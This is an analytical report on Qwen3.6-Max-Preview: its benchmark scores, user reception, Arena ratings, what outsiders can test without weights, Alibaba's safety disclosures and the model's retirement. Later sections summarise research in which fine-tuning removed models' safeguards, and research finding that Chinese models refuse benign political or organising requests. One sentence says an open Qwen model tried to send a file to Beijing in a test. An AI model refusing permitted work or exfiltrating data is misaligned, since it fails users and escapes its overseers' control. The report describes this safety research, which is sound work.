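Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview on version 4.0 within a few weeks of each other. Dataconomy records the results for Plus, and Design for Online and LLMBase both list the same figures for Max-Preview.

| Test | Plus | Max-Preview | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 50 | 51.8 | +1.8 |
| Coding Index | 42.9 | 44.9 | +2.0 |
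| SciCode | 40.7 | 46.9 | +6.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 43.9 | 43.9 | 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.7 | 28.9 | +3.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 88.2 | 88.8 | +0.6 |
| IFBench | 75.2 | 76.6 | +1.4 |
| AA-LCR | 69.7 | 69.7 | 0 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 97.7 | 95.9 | −1.8 |

The Artificial Analysis page for Plus confirms its scores on Terminal-Bench Hard, GPQA Diamond, IFBench and τ²-Bench. It now lists 27.8 for Humanity's Last Exam instead of 25.7, probably because Artificial Analysis changed the test's grading model in August. The older Plus score is the right one to compare with Max-Preview's 28.9, which also predates the change, and it gives a gain of 3.2 points rather than 1.1. The company's page for Max-Preview no longer shows any scores. The two copies of its scores agree, but both took their numbers from Artificial Analysis, so the agreement only rules out a copying error.

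The SciCode result is the best support for Alibaba's claims. Alibaba Cloud reported a gain of 6.3 points, and Artificial Analysis measured 6.2. This match also helps settle the disagreement over the launch figures, since some early reports gave a gain of 10.8. Both testers used the same problems, so the match can't show that Max-Preview would do equally well on other scientific programming, but it makes it unlikely that Alibaba's settings produced the improvement.

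Alibaba's claim of a 3.8-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not get the same confirmation. Artificial Analysis instead used the 44 tasks of Terminal-Bench Hard and ran each one three times. Both models scored 43.9 per cent, which corresponds to 58 successes in 132 attempts, though not necessarily on the same tasks. With only 44 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to 7.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of 3.8 points.

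Artificial Analysis also set tighter limits than Alibaba did, stopping an attempt after 100 rounds of commands, two hours or a million total input tokens. The token limit counts the history again each time it is resent, so the agent in the earlier pricing example would have passed a million on its 24th turn, even without preserved reasoning. Artificial Analysis found that its limits mostly cut off models stuck in a loop, but the test would still have been unlikely to reveal a model's strength at persisting with very long jobs.

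Max-Preview's 3.2-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam gives some support to the claim of "stronger world knowledge". The test has more than 2,000 text questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points and the gain is unlikely to be luck. But many of the questions require difficult reasoning as well as knowledge, and the score does not separate the two.

The evidence for better instruction following is weaker. Alibaba reported a gain of 2.8 points on its test of tool-call formats, but the model gained 1.4 points on IFBench, which tests other kinds of instructions. IFBench has 294 questions, so a gain that small could be due to chance.

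The drop on τ²-Bench matters very little, even for a model that Alibaba promoted for agents. In this test, the model acts as a support agent, and another language model plays a customer whose phone isn't working. The attempt succeeds if the phone service works at the end. Artificial Analysis ran 114 tasks three times each. Plus succeeded in 334 of the 342 attempts and Max-Preview in 328, a difference of six attempts. Both models were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly distinguish between them.

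SciCode and Humanity's Last Exam together account for about half of the 1.8-point rise in the index, assuming the tests had the same relative weights within their categories as in June. Most of the rest would have come from GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt. Artificial Analysis did not run SkillsBench or NL2Repo for the index, so its results neither support nor contradict the gains Alibaba reported on those two tests.

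### Correct answers, wrong answers and refusals

AA-Omniscience tests a model's factual knowledge and whether it declines to answer when it lacks that knowledge. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it can be negative. Declining to answer counts as zero.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer fully correctly. Max-Preview answered 37.7 per cent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 44.2 per cent. Its score follows from these two numbers:

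1. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 100 − 37.7 = 62.3 per cent of the questions.
2. It gave a wrong answer to 44.2 per cent of those, which is 27.5 per cent of all questions.
3. Its score was 37.7 − 27.5 = 10.2.

For the remaining 34.8 per cent of questions, the model declined to answer or gave a partly correct answer. The hallucination rate of 44.2 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 44.2 per cent of its answers were false.

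Qwen3.7-Max got a better score with fewer correct answers:

| Share of all questions | Max-Preview | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.7% | 30.1% |
| Wrong | 27.5% | 16.0% |
| Declined or partly correct | 34.8% | 53.9% |
| Hallucination rate | 44.2% | 22.9% |
| Score | 10 | 14 |

The newer model's rate of correct answers was 7.6 points lower than Max-Preview's, and its rate of wrong answers was 11.5 points lower. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* attributes the low hallucination rate partly to the model's readiness to decline questions. The newer model may contain less factual knowledge than Max-Preview, or it may contain about as much but have a higher confidence threshold for answering. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities because it doesn't show what the model would have answered when it declined.

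The scoring rule determines when a guess is worthwhile. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering changes its score on average by:

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

This is positive only when *p* is above one half. Suppose the two models had the same knowledge and Qwen3.7-Max just declined more often. It would then have skipped 19.1 per cent of the questions on which Max-Preview gave an answer. Max-Preview's answers to those would have been right only 40 per cent of the time, so declining would have been the better choice under this rule.

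The harm from a wrong answer depends on the job. If a wrong answer does *w* times as much harm as a correct answer does good, Max-Preview scores 37.7 − 27.5*w* and Qwen3.7-Max scores 30.1 − 16.0*w*, so Max-Preview scores higher only when *w* is below about 0.66. Someone collecting ideas to check later may do better with Max-Preview, while a company answering customers' questions about medicines would want the more cautious Qwen3.7-Max.

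Max-Preview's score of 10 on AA-Omniscience was ordinary for its level. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had almost the same overall index score, got 12, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 33. The difference between the two Qwen models on this test had little effect on their overall scores. Under the weights Artificial Analysis adopted in June (8 per cent for accuracy and 4 per cent for avoiding hallucinations), it would favour Qwen3.7-Max by about a quarter of a point.

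### The verbosity figures

Artificial Analysis defines "verbosity" as the number of output tokens, including reasoning tokens, that a model generates across the whole index. Max-Preview generated 73.9 million. Both this total and the model's rank can look high or low depending on which models it is compared with.

Qwen3.6-Max-Preview is verbose compared with the average for all models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* gives that average as 35 million tokens, while another DeepLearning.AI article, *Qwen3.7-Max, China's latest top model*, gives 24 million for typical models. Max-Preview used two to three times as many. But Artificial Analysis compares reasoning models with a group that also includes models without reasoning, which write far less. A small model that answers immediately lowers the average even if it gets most of the hard questions wrong.

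Among models with similar scores, Max-Preview was economical:

| Model | Index, version 4.0 | Output tokens | Output price per million | Output cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 51.8 | 73.9 million | $7.80 | $576 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 40 | 86 million | From $6.00 | At least $516 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 56.6 | 97 million | $7.50 | $728 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50 | 100 million | $3.00 | $300 |
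| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | 112 million | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 166 million | $4.00 | $664 |

Max-Preview needed about a quarter fewer tokens than Plus and scored slightly higher. It also used 14 per cent fewer than Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the earlier Max model that Artificial Analysis tested in January, and scored almost 12 points higher. Most of its competitors were more verbose on these tests.

The comparison with Kimi K2.6 shows why the price per token can mislead. Kimi's output price was about half of Max-Preview's, but Kimi used more than twice as many tokens, so its output for the full set of tests cost about 15 per cent more. Kimi also scored about two points higher, which a customer might well have considered worth another $88. Plus offered the best value of the three, since its output cost roughly half as much as Max-Preview's and it scored less than two points lower.

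These amounts exclude input, which can be a large part of the cost of running agents. The figure for Max-Preview also assumes that all output was billed at the lower of its two rates. Each 10% of output billed at the higher rate would have added $31. In January, The Decoder reported total costs of $1,510 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $2,322 for GPT-5.2, but those totals include input and are not directly comparable with the $576.

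Slow output may have made Max-Preview seem more verbose than it was, because users could mistake a long wait for a long reply. Design for Online lists its speed as 34.4 tokens per second, compared with 54 for Plus on the Artificial Analysis page and about 208 for Qwen3.7-Max. At those speeds, a reply of 10,000 tokens, including reasoning, would take almost five minutes with Max-Preview, about three with Plus and 48 seconds with Qwen3.7-Max. The speeds come from different dates, however, and can change with the load on Alibaba's servers.

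### Long reasoning and wordy answers

The total of 73.9 million tokens combines Max-Preview's reasoning with its visible answers, so it can't show whether those answers were wordy.

Most of the tokens were probably reasoning, because several of the tests leave little room for padding in the visible text. A model must answer GPQA Diamond questions with a letter from A to D, SciCode problems with a single block of code without examples, and Humanity's Last Exam questions with an explanation followed by a short answer. In the tests with agents, however, the commands and documents that a model writes also count as output, and the task may require a long document.

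Long reasoning and long answers affect people differently. At Max-Preview's price, a reply with 5,000 reasoning tokens and 300 visible ones costs 4.1 cents, while a reply with 500 reasoning tokens and 1,500 visible ones costs 1.6 cents. A reader in a chat window would complain about the length of the second reply, while a developer who pays for thousands of requests would complain about the cost of the first.

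Long reasoning can also be useful. Between the preview and final versions of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, token use rose from about 30 million to 86 million and the index score rose from 32 to 40. Alibaba had also trained the model further, so the extra reasoning may not explain the whole gain. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview then improved on the final version with fewer tokens, which suggests that better training can reduce how much reasoning a model needs.

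Customers who found the reasoning too long could cap it or turn it off, though this would probably have made the model less accurate on hard problems. Neither setting directly limited the length of the visible answer, so to shorten that they would have had to ask the model to be brief. Developers could tell whether the reasoning or the answer was too long by counting the tokens in each.

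## What users reported

Few people who discussed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview in its first days had used it. The main discussion was on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where a member posted Alibaba's announcement on 20 April 2026. The post received at least 629 points, which measure readers' approval. PromptZone, a site about writing prompts, counted 284 comments when the post had 547 points.

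Archived copies of the thread include the top-level comments but not the replies to them. Of the 24 readable comments, only one seems to describe using Max-Preview.

| What the commenter described | Comments |
|---|---|
| A trial, apparently of Max-Preview | 1 |
| Work with "Qwen", version not given | 2 |
| Work with other models, including open Qwen models on home computers | 5 |
| No work with any model | 16 |

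The last group wrote about the announcement, prices, closed weights or which model to run on a laptop.

### Fifteen seconds on a hard problem

Only one user in the Hacker News thread, johnnyApplePRNG, appears to have tried the model. About 16 hours after the thread opened, the user wrote that it was "nowhere near the power of ChatGPT 5.4 Pro", an OpenAI model built for long reasoning. According to the user, it ran for perhaps 15 seconds on a problem that would have taken the OpenAI model 15 minutes, and its answer was noticeably worse. The comment doesn't describe the problem or name the Qwen model, but given the thread, it most likely refers to Max-Preview, which was already open to the public in Qwen Studio.

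At the speed Design for Online lists for the model, 15 seconds of reasoning is about 500 tokens. Alibaba's API allowed up to 128k reasoning tokens, which would have taken more than an hour. The model therefore probably ended its reasoning before reaching a limit, unless Qwen Studio had a much lower one. Developers could not have used the `thinking_budget` setting to make the model reason longer, because it only sets a maximum.

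The comment is consistent with the independent measurements in one respect, since Max-Preview used fewer output tokens than most of its rivals on the Intelligence Index. But it's impossible to tell from the total whether the model was brief on easy questions, which wouldn't reduce quality, or stopped reasoning early on the hardest ones. This user seems to have seen it stop early at least once. A tester could check how common this was by comparing the length of the model's reasoning on problems it solved and problems it failed.

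### Good functions, weaker long sessions

Two other commenters described established habits of working with Qwen but didn't say which version they used. Both wrote within three hours of the announcement, so most of their experience must have been with earlier models.

One user, atilimcetin, was writing a real-time path tracer, a program that produces realistic images by simulating how light travels through a scene. The user had Claude, Gemini, GLM and Qwen check the mathematics and code, and reported that Claude and Gemini had given wrong or misleading information several times, while Qwen's information had always been correct and practical. As a result, the user had almost stopped using Claude and Gemini.

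Alibaba's listed benchmarks don't cover this field, and the user apparently knew enough about it to recognise a wrong answer. But "always" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comment doesn't say how many questions the user asked. Even if Qwen had answered 20 such questions without a mistake, its true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Max-Preview also scored far below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, which seems to conflict with the comment, but both can be true because a general test contains little about rendering.

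The other user, jdw64, tested Opus, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen on programming. Qwen did much better than Opus on single functions and methods, and sometimes on security tasks. But over a whole project, jdw64 found Claude the better independent assistant and Qwen more useful for generating one function at a time.

The user jdw64 blamed problems in long sessions on the context cache, which expires quickly and matches strictly. That explains a high bill but not poor code, because the model receives the same input whether or not it is cached. If the code did get worse, a likelier cause is that Qwen models ignored their reasoning from earlier turns by default, or that they handled a long history badly.

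Artificial Analysis's results show a similar pattern for Max-Preview. Its largest gain over Qwen3.6-Plus was on SciCode, where a model writes individual functions, and it did not improve on Terminal-Bench Hard, which consists of long command-line jobs. However, Alibaba's own tests did show gains on long jobs. The similarity is suggestive at best, also because jdw64 may never have used Max-Preview.

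A third user, alex7o, had not tried the Max models but reported that an open Qwen model with 122 billion parameters had followed documentation more accurately than Opus. The user argued that a model can score higher than others on benchmarks and still be the wrong choice for a particular task.

### Complaints about the announcement and access

Three commenters objected that Alibaba had compared Max-Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. One of them, jjice, excused the absence of the just-released Opus 4.7 but found it hard to take the comparison in good faith without Opus 4.6. A fourth commenter asked why there were no OpenAI models and doubted GLM-5.1's high scores. If GLM-5.1 really beat Opus 4.5 so clearly, this commenter would have expected to read about programmers leaving Claude Code and Codex for it. The commenters didn't need access to Max-Preview to make these objections,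 and the scores that Anthropic and OpenAI had published support them.

Another user had been trying for a week to buy Alibaba's Coding Plan to use Qwen3.6-Plus, and had found it out of stock every time. The plan did not include Max-Preview, but the complaint shows that users can report availability problems that benchmarks don't measure. Alibaba may have been short of computing capacity, or it could have limited sales because heavy users made the plan unprofitable.

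Several people regretted the closed weights. One described a pattern of giving models away to win attention and then making everything proprietary, and feared that ordinary people would no longer be able to run their own. Another accused Chinese developers of closing their models while raising prices, in some cases by 100 per cent. Max-Preview's increase was smaller, with output costing 30 per cent more than the lowest price for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The increase in input price for Qwen3.7-Max, a month later, was closer to 100 per cent.

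A user who ran Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters at home thought the gap between them and the hosted Max was real but shrinking. The user wondered how soon open models would make hosted ones unnecessary for most work. Another asked whether "preview" meant the weights would be released later, although Alibaba Cloud had described it as a preview of a proprietary model.

Many users took Max-Preview for Qwen's first closed flagship, partly because people who followed Qwen for its downloadable models could easily miss the hosted ones. One commenter, trvz, knew all the open Qwen3.5 models and the one open Qwen3.6 model but had only just heard of Plus, 18 days after its launch.

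### Reviews, wordy answers and slow output

Published reviews add little first-hand evidence. *Qwen 3.6 Max Preview Tops in Agentic Coding at Low Cost* does name its tasks: interactive web interfaces, 3D scenes built with the Three.js library, browser games and landing pages for software companies. It reports that work went more smoothly and results were more reliable than with Plus.

However, the article compares the model with "Claude 3.5 Opus", which Anthropic never released, and with GLM-4.1 instead of GLM-5.1. It also wrongly credits Max-Preview with a context window of a million tokens and good results on multimodal tasks. The model accepted only text, which a careful tester would have noticed. Even if the tests took place as described, small web pages and games are mostly self-contained programs, so they are weak evidence of how the model handles the long sessions that jdw64 found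 difficult.

Product Hunt's page for Max-Preview shows a summary of user reviews, but the reviews are about Qwen3 in general. Reviewers praise it as a fast, lightweight model for quick prototypes and complain about how it handles chat history and how hard it is to edit earlier results. The praise for speed hardly fits Max-Preview, which Design for Online ranked 222nd fastest of 244 models. A live reading on the same page was even slower, at 25 tokens per second after a wait of more than four seconds for the first token.

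In the 24 archived Hacker News comments, nobody calls Max-Preview slow or wordy. The only commenter who mentioned the length of its output complained that it thought too little. The charge of verbosity is therefore based on token counts, not on these commenters' experience. Most of them had not tried the model, so the lack of complaints doesn't refute the charge. One commenter expected "ridiculous" results on "Celebras", presumably Cerebras, whose chips generate text very quickly. Because the weights are closed, only Alibaba could have arranged to run the model there.

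### Blind votes on Arena

Arena, formerly LM Arena, collected far more opinions by having users vote between pairs of unnamed models. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that the site converts these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. This formula finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. As in an Elo system, the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

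Max-Preview joined the text ranking on 30 April, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). On 18 November, Arena (2026) ranked it 64th of 422 models, based on 9,191,536 votes across all models. Arena's summary does not include Max-Preview's rating, but it was probably in the 1460s. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked 52nd and Grok 4.1 ranked 65th, and CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* had listed them at 1469 and 1461 in March. Ratings drift a little as votes come in; Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 1501 to 1497 over the same months.

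The model's rank looks worse than its rating. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the November ranking with 1526, about 60 points more, so voters would have preferred Max-Preview's answer to Gemini's about 41 per cent of the time. The earlier Qwen3.5-Max-Preview was 14th in March with 1464, but newer models arrived, and eight months later a rating in the 1460s ranked some 50 places lower. The similar ratings of the two Qwen previews suggest that voters saw little difference between them, though the older one had only 4,300 votes and a margin of error of 9 points.

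Voters did prefer Max-Preview to older closed models in the same line:

| Model | Text rank, 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 64 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 110 |
| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 201 |
| Qwen-Max-0919 | 269 |

Arena votes and test scores rank Max-Preview differently against other companies' models. Both Alibaba and Artificial Analysis scored it above Claude Opus 4.5, but Arena's voters put Opus 4.5 slightly ahead, even without its extended reasoning. Meta's Muse Spark, which scored about the same as Max-Preview on the Intelligence Index, ranked 19th on Arena. Arena's visitors mostly ask everyday questions and vote for the answer they like, which may not be the correct one. CodeSOTA warns that rankings may differ for work that requires verified facts or specialist knowledge. The SciCode score is more useful for choosing a model for scientific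 programming, while Arena is the better guide for a general chat service.

Since March, Arena had been turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into blind votes between two randomly chosen models. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat. When Arena began to count these votes on 12 May, it added a term for each bias to its formula to estimate and remove both effects. It could not correct for any changes Alibaba may have made to Max-Preview.

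Programming, which Alibaba promoted most, has a separate ranking called Code Arena, where people compare websites and apps that the models build. On 20 April Arena announced that Qwen3.6-Plus had come seventh in this ranking, with a score of 1476, and 36th in the one for text. Max-Preview joined Code Arena on 7 May. In a summary of 5 June, based on 352,929 votes for 85 models, Arena lists only the models that performed best for their price. Qwen3.7-Max is among them with 1537, but Max-Preview is not. Its absence may be unrelated to the quality of its code, because Arena left it out of a similar comparison for text for lack of cost data.

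## What outsiders could check without the weights

While Alibaba sold access to Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, anyone could send it questions and grade the answers, which is enough for most benchmarks and many safety tests. But nobody outside Alibaba could inspect the model's internals or keep a copy. The table compares it with Qwen3.6-27B, the open model that Alibaba released two days later.

| Task | Open Qwen3.6-27B | Max-Preview, while on sale |
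|---|---|---|
| Run a benchmark | Yes | Yes |
| Read the model's written reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Read its internal activations | Yes | No |
| Retrain it to see whether safeguards hold | Yes | Only if Alibaba offered this as a service |
| Measure its electricity use | Yes | No |
| Fix the exact version | Yes | No |
| Keep test data on one's own machines | Yes | No |
| Repeat a study years later | Yes, with a saved copy | No |

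### Testing what the model writes

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, covers Qwen3.6-27B as well as closed models such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT 5 Mini. Researchers could have run a test like this on Max-Preview too, because it requires only the model's answers. A thousand replies of 5,000 tokens each, including reasoning, would have cost about $39 at the model's output price.

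A test through an API measures the whole service, which may include more than the model. A company can screen questions before they reach the model and replies before they reach the customer. If Max-Preview refused a request, a tester couldn't be sure whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

This uncertainty especially affects research on political censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with requests that differed only in the place they concerned. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They also refused more often when the user wanted help organising people, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government.

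A restriction in the service affects only that company's customers, while a restriction in the weights is present in every copy of the model. Liu and colleagues could not separate the two in their experiments, but they found the same difference in open-weight models, which suggests that at least part of the restriction is in the weights.

Researchers can run a downloaded model on their own computers, without the developer's filters, so any refusals that remain must come from the weights. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work that traced censorship in DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, to the weights and not just the API.

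Testers could get only weaker evidence about Max-Preview. Alibaba returned the model's reasoning separately from its answer, so a tester could have checked whether the reasoning mentioned refusing. An immediate refusal with no reasoning would have suggested a filter but not proved there was one.

### Looking inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers study activations because a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced its answer. Max-Preview's API returned text but no activations.

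*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes tools for reading the activations of open Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for every layer. This is a separate network that rebuilds the layer's activations from a much larger set of features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic. Researchers can then see which features a prompt activates, or strengthen one and watch how the answer changes.

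*Inter-Model Semantic Hub* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3.6-27B that would have been impossible through an API. The researchers transferred internal representations from a model of DNA into language models without changing the language models' weights, and measured the effect layer by layer. In Qwen3.6-27B, the gain was 1.1 at layer 0, 22.5 at layer 2 and about 28 from layer 10 to layer 13. It then fell to 7 at layer 31 and stayed close to zero from layer 44 through the final layer, 63. The model could apparently use the transferred information in its early and middle layers, but not in the last third.

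A model's electricity use is hard to determine from outside. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B with and without thinking mode, and at two levels of numerical precision. The full-precision weights take up 51.8 GiB and the compressed ones 28.8 GiB, so either version fits on a single large data-centre chip. A customer of Max-Preview could time the replies and check the bill, but could not tell which chips Alibaba used or how many other customers shared them.

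### Retraining as a safety test

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, often on a small set of examples. Researchers use it to test how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several such studies. In one, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. In another, Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples to make models harmful. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards.

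Developers of open models rarely publish this kind of test. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open model whose developer had reported deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release. But when the weights are public, others can run the tests the developer skipped.

Customers had no copy of Max-Preview, so the risk of them retraining it was smaller. But fine-tuning can also show whether a model that refuses a dangerous request could fulfil it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes research that adapted open models for biological and cyber misuse and compared their abilities with those of other open and closed models. If Max-Preview had refused to explain how to attack a power station, an API user could not have told from the refusal whether the model could do so. Clever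 prompts might have got around the refusal, but if they failed, that would not have shown that the model lacked the ability.

### Versions, private data and repeat studies

A researcher who downloads a model can record exactly which files they used. This record is necessary even for open models because developers sometimes change the files after release. The energy study gives 24 April as the date for both open Qwen3.6 models, although Qwen had released one on 16 April and the other on 22 April. That is probably the date of a later update, perhaps only to the documentation. Since Max-Preview had no dated version, a researcher could record only the day of the test.

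Keeping data on one's own machines matters to a hospital testing a model on patient records and to anyone who writes benchmarks. Sending secret test questions through a developer's API reveals them to the developer, which could then train on them, deliberately or by accident, and inflate later scores. Testers can keep the questions on their own computers if they use Qwen3.6-27B.

Open weights let researchers repeat a study after a company stops hosting the model. Alibaba Cloud's *Model deprecation* (2025) lists open models that the company stopped hosting on 20 August 2025, including the Qwen1.5 model with 110 billion parameters. Anyone who has the weights can still run that model. Qwen-Max-0428, the closed flagship that scored only slightly higher in 2024, was never available for download, so researchers looking today for differences that nobody tested at the time could examine only the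 open model.

Alibaba keeps the training data of its open models private too, so even people who download Qwen3.6-27B can't directly check whether its training data included benchmark questions.

### What Alibaba published about safety

Alibaba Cloud's launch post for Max-Preview contains no safety evaluation. It covers coding, knowledge and instruction following, but not how often the model refused harmful requests or how easily users could get around its safeguards. Its closest claim is that the model has better "knowledge reliability", but the text gives no score for this.

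Some developers release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's tests and known risks. Alibaba seems not to have published one for Max-Preview. This was not unusual for the company. In August it launched the hosted Qwen3.8-Max without a technical report or model card, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, and added a model card only when it released the weights nine days later.

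Even a model card may include little about safety. *Position: Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate safety card for open models. Developers would use it to report how the model handles medical questions and child safety, how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards, and whether they repeated their tests after later stages of training. A customer could not have filled in any of these fields from Max-Preview's launch post.

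Chinese rules from 2023 also require providers of generative AI, including Alibaba, to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, as Liu and colleagues explain. Public services that could influence opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Companies submit these assessments to the authorities, so customers learn little from them. The rules also deal mainly with what a service may tell the public, rather than whether a programming agent might delete files or help with a cyberattack.

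In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, gave Alibaba Cloud a D− in its AI Safety Index, near the bottom of the eight companies it graded. The institute grades companies mostly on their policies and disclosures, and Max-Preview did not yet exist, so the grade is better evidence of Alibaba's openness on safety than of this model's behaviour.

No outside group seems to have published a safety or censorship test of Max-Preview, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The model was the newest in its line for only about a month, and researchers who wanted to study a Qwen model could use the open ones for free. Neither Alibaba nor anyone else seems to have published evidence that Max-Preview was safe, but Alibaba presumably gave it some safety training, so the lack of tests is not evidence that it was dangerous.

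Alibaba disclosed more about safety when it launched Qwen4-Max than it had for Max-Preview. It described its weapons-related safety training and the removal of cyberattack data, but not the results. According to Stan, it kept data on defensive security work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. Removing the attack data may therefore have a limited effect, because finding flaws is also part of an attacker's work.

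### The safety case for closed weights

Closed weights let a developer keep control of a model after release. The developer can watch for suspicious requests, block the customers who send them, and filter dangerous answers. It can also fix a fault for everyone at once or shut the model down. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that developers of open models can't rely on protections around the model, because other people run it. They have to prepare for many altered versions, and current safeguards for the weights typically fail against at least some kinds of tampering.

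In Cohere's test, the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file to Beijing. Alibaba could not then recall the copies people had already downloaded, but it could have replaced a faulty Max-Preview on its own servers. However, any agent that used Max-Preview sent the files it read to Alibaba's servers, because the model ran there.

Closed weights give only partial protection. *MAIAM* notes that Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. It argues that the same attack is much cheaper when the weights are public, and that the developer then can't undo it. A closed model's safety also depends on its operator's monitoring, which outsiders can't inspect. Alibaba's launch post does not describe any monitoring of Max-Preview.

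Keeping Max-Preview closed probably prevented little harm, because someone looking for a strong model to misuse could have downloaded Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, which scored slightly higher on the Intelligence Index. The argument for closed weights is much stronger for a model that can do something dangerous that no open model can.

Governments have been cautious about restricting open weights. A 2024 US government report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended that officials develop the means to monitor the risks and act if necessary. Models have become far more capable since then, so the evidence may now justify restrictions.

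Safety can justify withholding a model's weights but not its test results. A company can publish a detailed system card for a closed model, or give selected researchers deeper access under a contract. Alibaba's commercial reasons for closing the weights would not have prevented it from doing either.

### The withdrawal

Under Alibaba Cloud's rules, Alibaba must announce a preview model's retirement at least 14 days before ending the service. From the day of the announcement, new customers can't use the model, and Alibaba may gradually reduce how many requests existing customers can send. An older international version of the rules, from August 2025, had no separate category for previews and required at least 30 days' notice.

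Alibaba publishes the announcement and notifies customers who have used the model in the previous three months. When the service ends, it removes the model's documentation, so anyone checking a retired model's limits or features has to rely on archived pages and resellers' listings.

Alibaba's list of retired models includes a batch dated 10 October 2026, with six separate notices. The list does not name the models, but EmpirioLabs gave the same date for Max-Preview, so the batch probably included it. OpenRouter gave 9 October.

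The one-day difference is probably due to time zones. Alibaba Cloud's *Notice on the Decommissioning of Certain Historical Mainline Models* set the end of service for an earlier batch at midnight Beijing time. If Alibaba used the same hour in October, Max-Preview was due to stop at the start of 10 October in Beijing, which was the afternoon of 9 October in London.

OpenRouter now says that no provider has served the model since 8 November, which is harder to explain. Alibaba's rules allow it to postpone a retirement, so the service may have run for another month. OpenRouter may also have removed its listing some time after requests began to fail. The exact day the service ended is therefore uncertain.

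In the earlier notice, Alibaba said it would retire several old model names on 13 July, including qwen-max, and recommended the "latest Qwen3.6 series" as the replacement. A customer who switched from qwen-max to Max-Preview, the nearest equivalent by name, would have had to switch again within three months.

### Why the score went from 51.8 to 28

Artificial Analysis gave Max-Preview 51.8 points on its Intelligence Index in the spring and an estimated 28 in October. The October score comes from a later version of the index, so the drop doesn't mean the model got worse.

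A composite score can fall a long way when the testing company replaces easy tests with hard ones. On seven of the tests in version 4.0, Max-Preview's published scores have a simple average of about 64. If we leave out the three on which it did best (τ²-Bench, GPQA Diamond and IFBench), the average drops to 47:

(46.9 + 43.9 + 28.9 + 69.7) / 4 = 47.4

The model's answers are the same in both calculations. Artificial Analysis weights its tests differently, so this doesn't reproduce the actual change, but it shows how a model's score can fall 17 points when the model hasn't changed.

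By November, little of the spring index was left. Artificial Analysis lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, and only four of them are descendants of tests in version 4.0:

| Version 4.0 | Version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| AA-Omniscience | AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | HLE-Diamond |
| CritPt | CritPt v2, hard subset |
| GDPval-AA, τ²-Bench, SciCode, AA-LCR, IFBench, GPQA Diamond | No direct successor |
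| – | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode 2.0, GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |

The scores can't rule out a real change in the model either. Alibaba could update a preview without renaming it, and outsiders could detect an update only by running the same tests under the same conditions on two dates. The October figure was also an estimate, which probably means Artificial Analysis had not run every test in that version on Max-Preview.

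Max-Preview has no score on version 5.0.1. Artificial Analysis gives the reason as "No publicly available API", so the missing score doesn't reflect the model's quality.
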